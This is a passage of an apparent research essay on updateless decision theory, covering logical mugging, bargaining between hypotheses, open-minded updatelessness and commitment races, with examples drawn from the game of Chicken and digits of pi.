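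An agent that will learn the answers to ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 possible sets of answers to plan for. If it can choose between two acts in each case, there are more than 10³⁰⁸ policies. Garrabrant concludes that the early agent has to hand control to a more powerful agent that it doesn't understand. He compares this to a person trying to get an AI to do what they want. The early agent needs a centre of control simple enough for it to understand now, and its later selves have to use all their extra ability on behalf of that same centre.

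Logical mugging hides the problem, because "pay when asked" is one bit and anybody can follow it. A bargain usually needs more than that. In the digit example, the agent could pass on the policy it has worked out, the fair prior that fits the policy, or the bargaining rule itself with the payoffs left for later. Suppose it believes that the predictor returns 10 for 1, and its later self discovers that the true figure is 20:

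- If the later self has the old policy, it gives up 80 on even, which is close to the 77.5 that a new bargain would select.
- If it has the old fair prior, which gives even 10/11, it gives up all 100.
- If it has the rule, it can work out 77.5 for itself.

Passing on the rule looks best, but the later self already knows that the digit is odd. It has to work out what its counterpart in the even world would have wanted, even though it can now prove that world contradictory, and then divide the gains as if it hadn't seen the proof.

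Whether an agent can trust a successor it doesn't understand is an old question in this field. Early work required agents to prove that their successors' actions would meet some standard. This ran into Löb's theorem, which in effect prevents a consistent proof system from proving, in general, that whatever it proves is true. Demski and colleagues avoid the obstacle by using agents that reason with probabilities. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski explains that an agent that could write down somebody else's beliefs in full would still prefer its own. But Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are, and she can think the same about her own future beliefs. He adds that she may be unable to plan for every way her future beliefs might turn out, because her present beliefs would have to contain them, and they could be just as large or larger.

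That kind of trust concerns the later self's accuracy. But the even counterpart needs the later self to remain loyal to it after showing that it is impossible, and a record of being right about mathematics is no evidence of that loyalty.

### Possibilities nobody had thought of

An early agent may also leave parties out because it hasn't thought of them. Macé, Clifton and Kollin distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty in *Open-minded updatelessness*. A board game player may be unsure which card comes next, but may also be unaware that a certain rule exists. An updateless agent that made a commitment before learning of the rule has to decide whether the commitment still holds.

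The example is Chicken, a game in which two drivers head for each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice gets 0 if only her opponent swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. If her opponent predicts what she would do and then does what is best for itself, her best policy is never to swerve, since the opponent will foresee this and swerve. But the opponent may instead be crazy, with probability c, and never swerve whatever she does. Never swerving is then worth −10c, while a policy of swerving when the opponent keeps going is worth −1, so she should be ready to swerve if c is above 1/10.

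Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy opponents. She plans never to swerve, and the possibility occurs to her only when she sees the other car keep coming. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to the plan. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have started with if it had known of the possibility, then follows the policy that would have been best under that prior. If Alice is open-minded and thinks she should have given crazy opponents a probability of one half, never swerving was worth −5 in expectation, so she swerves. She revises the prior from which she chooses her policy but remains updateless about everything else, so she doesn't count the oncoming car as evidence about which kind of opponent she has met.

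An ordinary opponent can exploit this by driving on just so that the idea occurs to her. Alice then loses 1, where a closed-minded driver would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can both always avoid this kind of exploitation and always follow the policy that looks best under the revised prior. They prefer the second property, because an agent without it would sometimes crash into a crazy opponent by following a prior that left such opponents out.

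In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, someone who had written an earlier essay on commitment races, in which agents hurry to bind themselves before others can, objected that if people revise their priors whenever somebody does something crazy, others will commit to crazy things to make them revise. The reply was that Alice would have wanted to be ready to swerve if she had known about crazy opponents all along, so others can only gain by making her aware of things she would have wanted to know. That seems right, but it relies on Alice choosing a sensible value for c in the middle of a game, at a moment her opponent has picked.

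Reconstructing a prior is even harder when the new possibility is logical. If an agent learns of a conjecture and its proof at the same time, it has to work out how probable the conjecture would have seemed had it thought of it at the beginning, and nobody has a good method for that. A defender of the open-minded approach acknowledged this difficulty in the same exchange, but said that decision theories that rely on logical priors generally face it. Reverse Bayesianism, a proposal for new possibilities in general, keeps the probabilities of the old possibilities in the same proportions, so if rain and sunshine were equally likely before the agent thought of snow, they still are. It doesn't settle how much probability snow gets. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, finds that arguments that agree on how to respond to new evidence support several different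 rules for new possibilities.

An agent can also revise its prior because it has thought harder about how to set priors. To argue for this, Demski imagines that we have built an updateless machine, know exactly what people value, and only have to give the machine a prior. We want it to use our own prior, which we have narrowed down to two candidates. If the machine were updateless about which one is right, it might cause a catastrophe by the standards of the right one, so we would want it to find out. Demski thinks we are in the same position as the machine, since we are still working out which prior to endorse. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a LessWrong topic page that he edited in May 2026, includes Geometric UDT.

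Under the open-minded rule, a newly considered possibility should reopen the bargain, because the agent asks what it would have agreed to had every possibility been represented. Suppose the agent in the digit example has settled on x = 0.8 and y = 1, then realises that the predictor might be a cheat who keeps whatever the agent gives up, and assigns this a probability of 10 per cent. If the party for each parity takes that risk into account, the gains become 135y − 100x and 900x − 100y, and x falls to about 0.73. If the cheat hypothesis is a separate party, any gift leaves it worse off, so it vetoes them all. An ordinary updateless agent would keep giving the full amount for either parity as long as the chance of a cheat was below a third.

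The effect also depends on when the idea occurs to the agent. Macé and colleagues allow the agent to switch only to policies that match what it has already done. If it has already given up 80, every remaining policy leaves the cheat hypothesis worse off than no deal would have, so Nash's rule has no acceptable outcome. The agent could start again with its present position as the disagreement point. But then the hypotheses it thought of first keep their gains, and later ones are left with losses from before they were included in the bargaining.

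### The cost of ignoring what one knows

Soto thinks that troubles like these come from a trade-off that no agent can avoid. Knowing a digit of pi may help the agent in many situations it can't foresee. But if it lets its choices depend on the digit, its counterparts no longer act together, and it loses the gains from coordination. If it knew exactly when the digit would matter and when coordination would, there would be no conflict. It could commit, for instance, to using the digit only when a quiz-show host asks for it. But it has to decide without knowing which situations are coming.

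The trade-off becomes dangerous in Chicken, where a driver who responds to what the opponent does avoids a crash but can be bullied. Committing early prevents the bullying, but the driver may have very poor beliefs at that point. Thinking about what the opponent will do is a way of learning about it, so an agent may want to commit before it has thought very much, and two agents that both reason this way will crash. Soto argues against learning everything first and then deciding which information to use, because that decision will itself depend on everything the agent has learned, or else the agent isn't using the information at all. The model of logical learning he built with Demski has a free parameter for exactly what to update on.

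Bargaining can fail as a middle way, even though the updateful policy is the disagreement point and the hypotheses depart from it only by agreement. Suppose Alice's "ordinary opponent" and "crazy opponent" hypotheses bargain. An updateful Alice swerves when the other car keeps coming, so both kinds of opponent keep going and she gets −1 either way. If she never swerves, she does 1 better under the ordinary hypothesis and 9 worse under the crazy one. If each hypothesis has its own seat in the bargaining, the crazy one vetoes that policy, however improbable the hypothesis is. Alice then still swerves, so any opponent can beat her once she has thought of crazy ones.

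The result depends on how the bargain is set up. In the last row below, the disagreement point is each hypothesis's worst result, and the probabilities are the exponents. Alice may also choose between the two policies by lottery, and the opponent can foresee the lottery's outcome.

| How Alice decides | 5% chance of a crazy opponent | 50% chance of a crazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updateless choice, or a bargain with one shared seat | Never swerves | Swerves if the opponent keeps going |
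| Separate seats, updateful disagreement point | Swerves if the opponent keeps going | Swerves if the opponent keeps going |
| Separate seats, worst result as disagreement point | Never swerves, with probability 95% | Never swerves, with probability 50% |

When Alice allots the seats and fixes the disagreement point, she has to make the choice that Soto describes. She could study her opponents before deciding who gets a seat, but they could take advantage of that too.

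Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Soto that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because for such an agent learning just means reacting to news as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said that "being scared" of information had been a caricature. But the agent must decide in advance whether its actions should depend on a piece of information, and he thinks no rule for deciding this works for every set of beliefs. Agents with different priors will decide differently and may fail to coordinate. Soto's position seems stronger, because although Yudkowsky's account removes any reason to stay ignorant, the past self whose wishes the agent follows may have known very little.

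Another reader hoped that agents could choose a joint policy by some rule for combining everyone's interests, and refuse to give way to bullies often enough that bullies should expect to lose by bullying. Soto answered that other agents might have a different idea of fairness and punish anyone who departed from it. The same problem arises when separate agents use Nash's rule, since another agent may prefer equal gains. It matters less inside a single agent, where nobody else has to accept the rule.

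A more radical reply was to update on all calculations and be updateless only about observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. The reader who proposed it accepted losing money in logical muggings, which seemed unlikely to be common. The agent would have no bargain to make over a digit of pi. Unless it had bound itself beforehand, it would also turn down the pair of mirror-image muggings on one digit, and so forgo $9,900 whether the digit is even or odd. Soto replied that situations with this structure may be common when agents bargain with one another, and that no sharp line separates calculation from observation. For example, an agent that reads a digit off a calculator's screen seems to be doing both.
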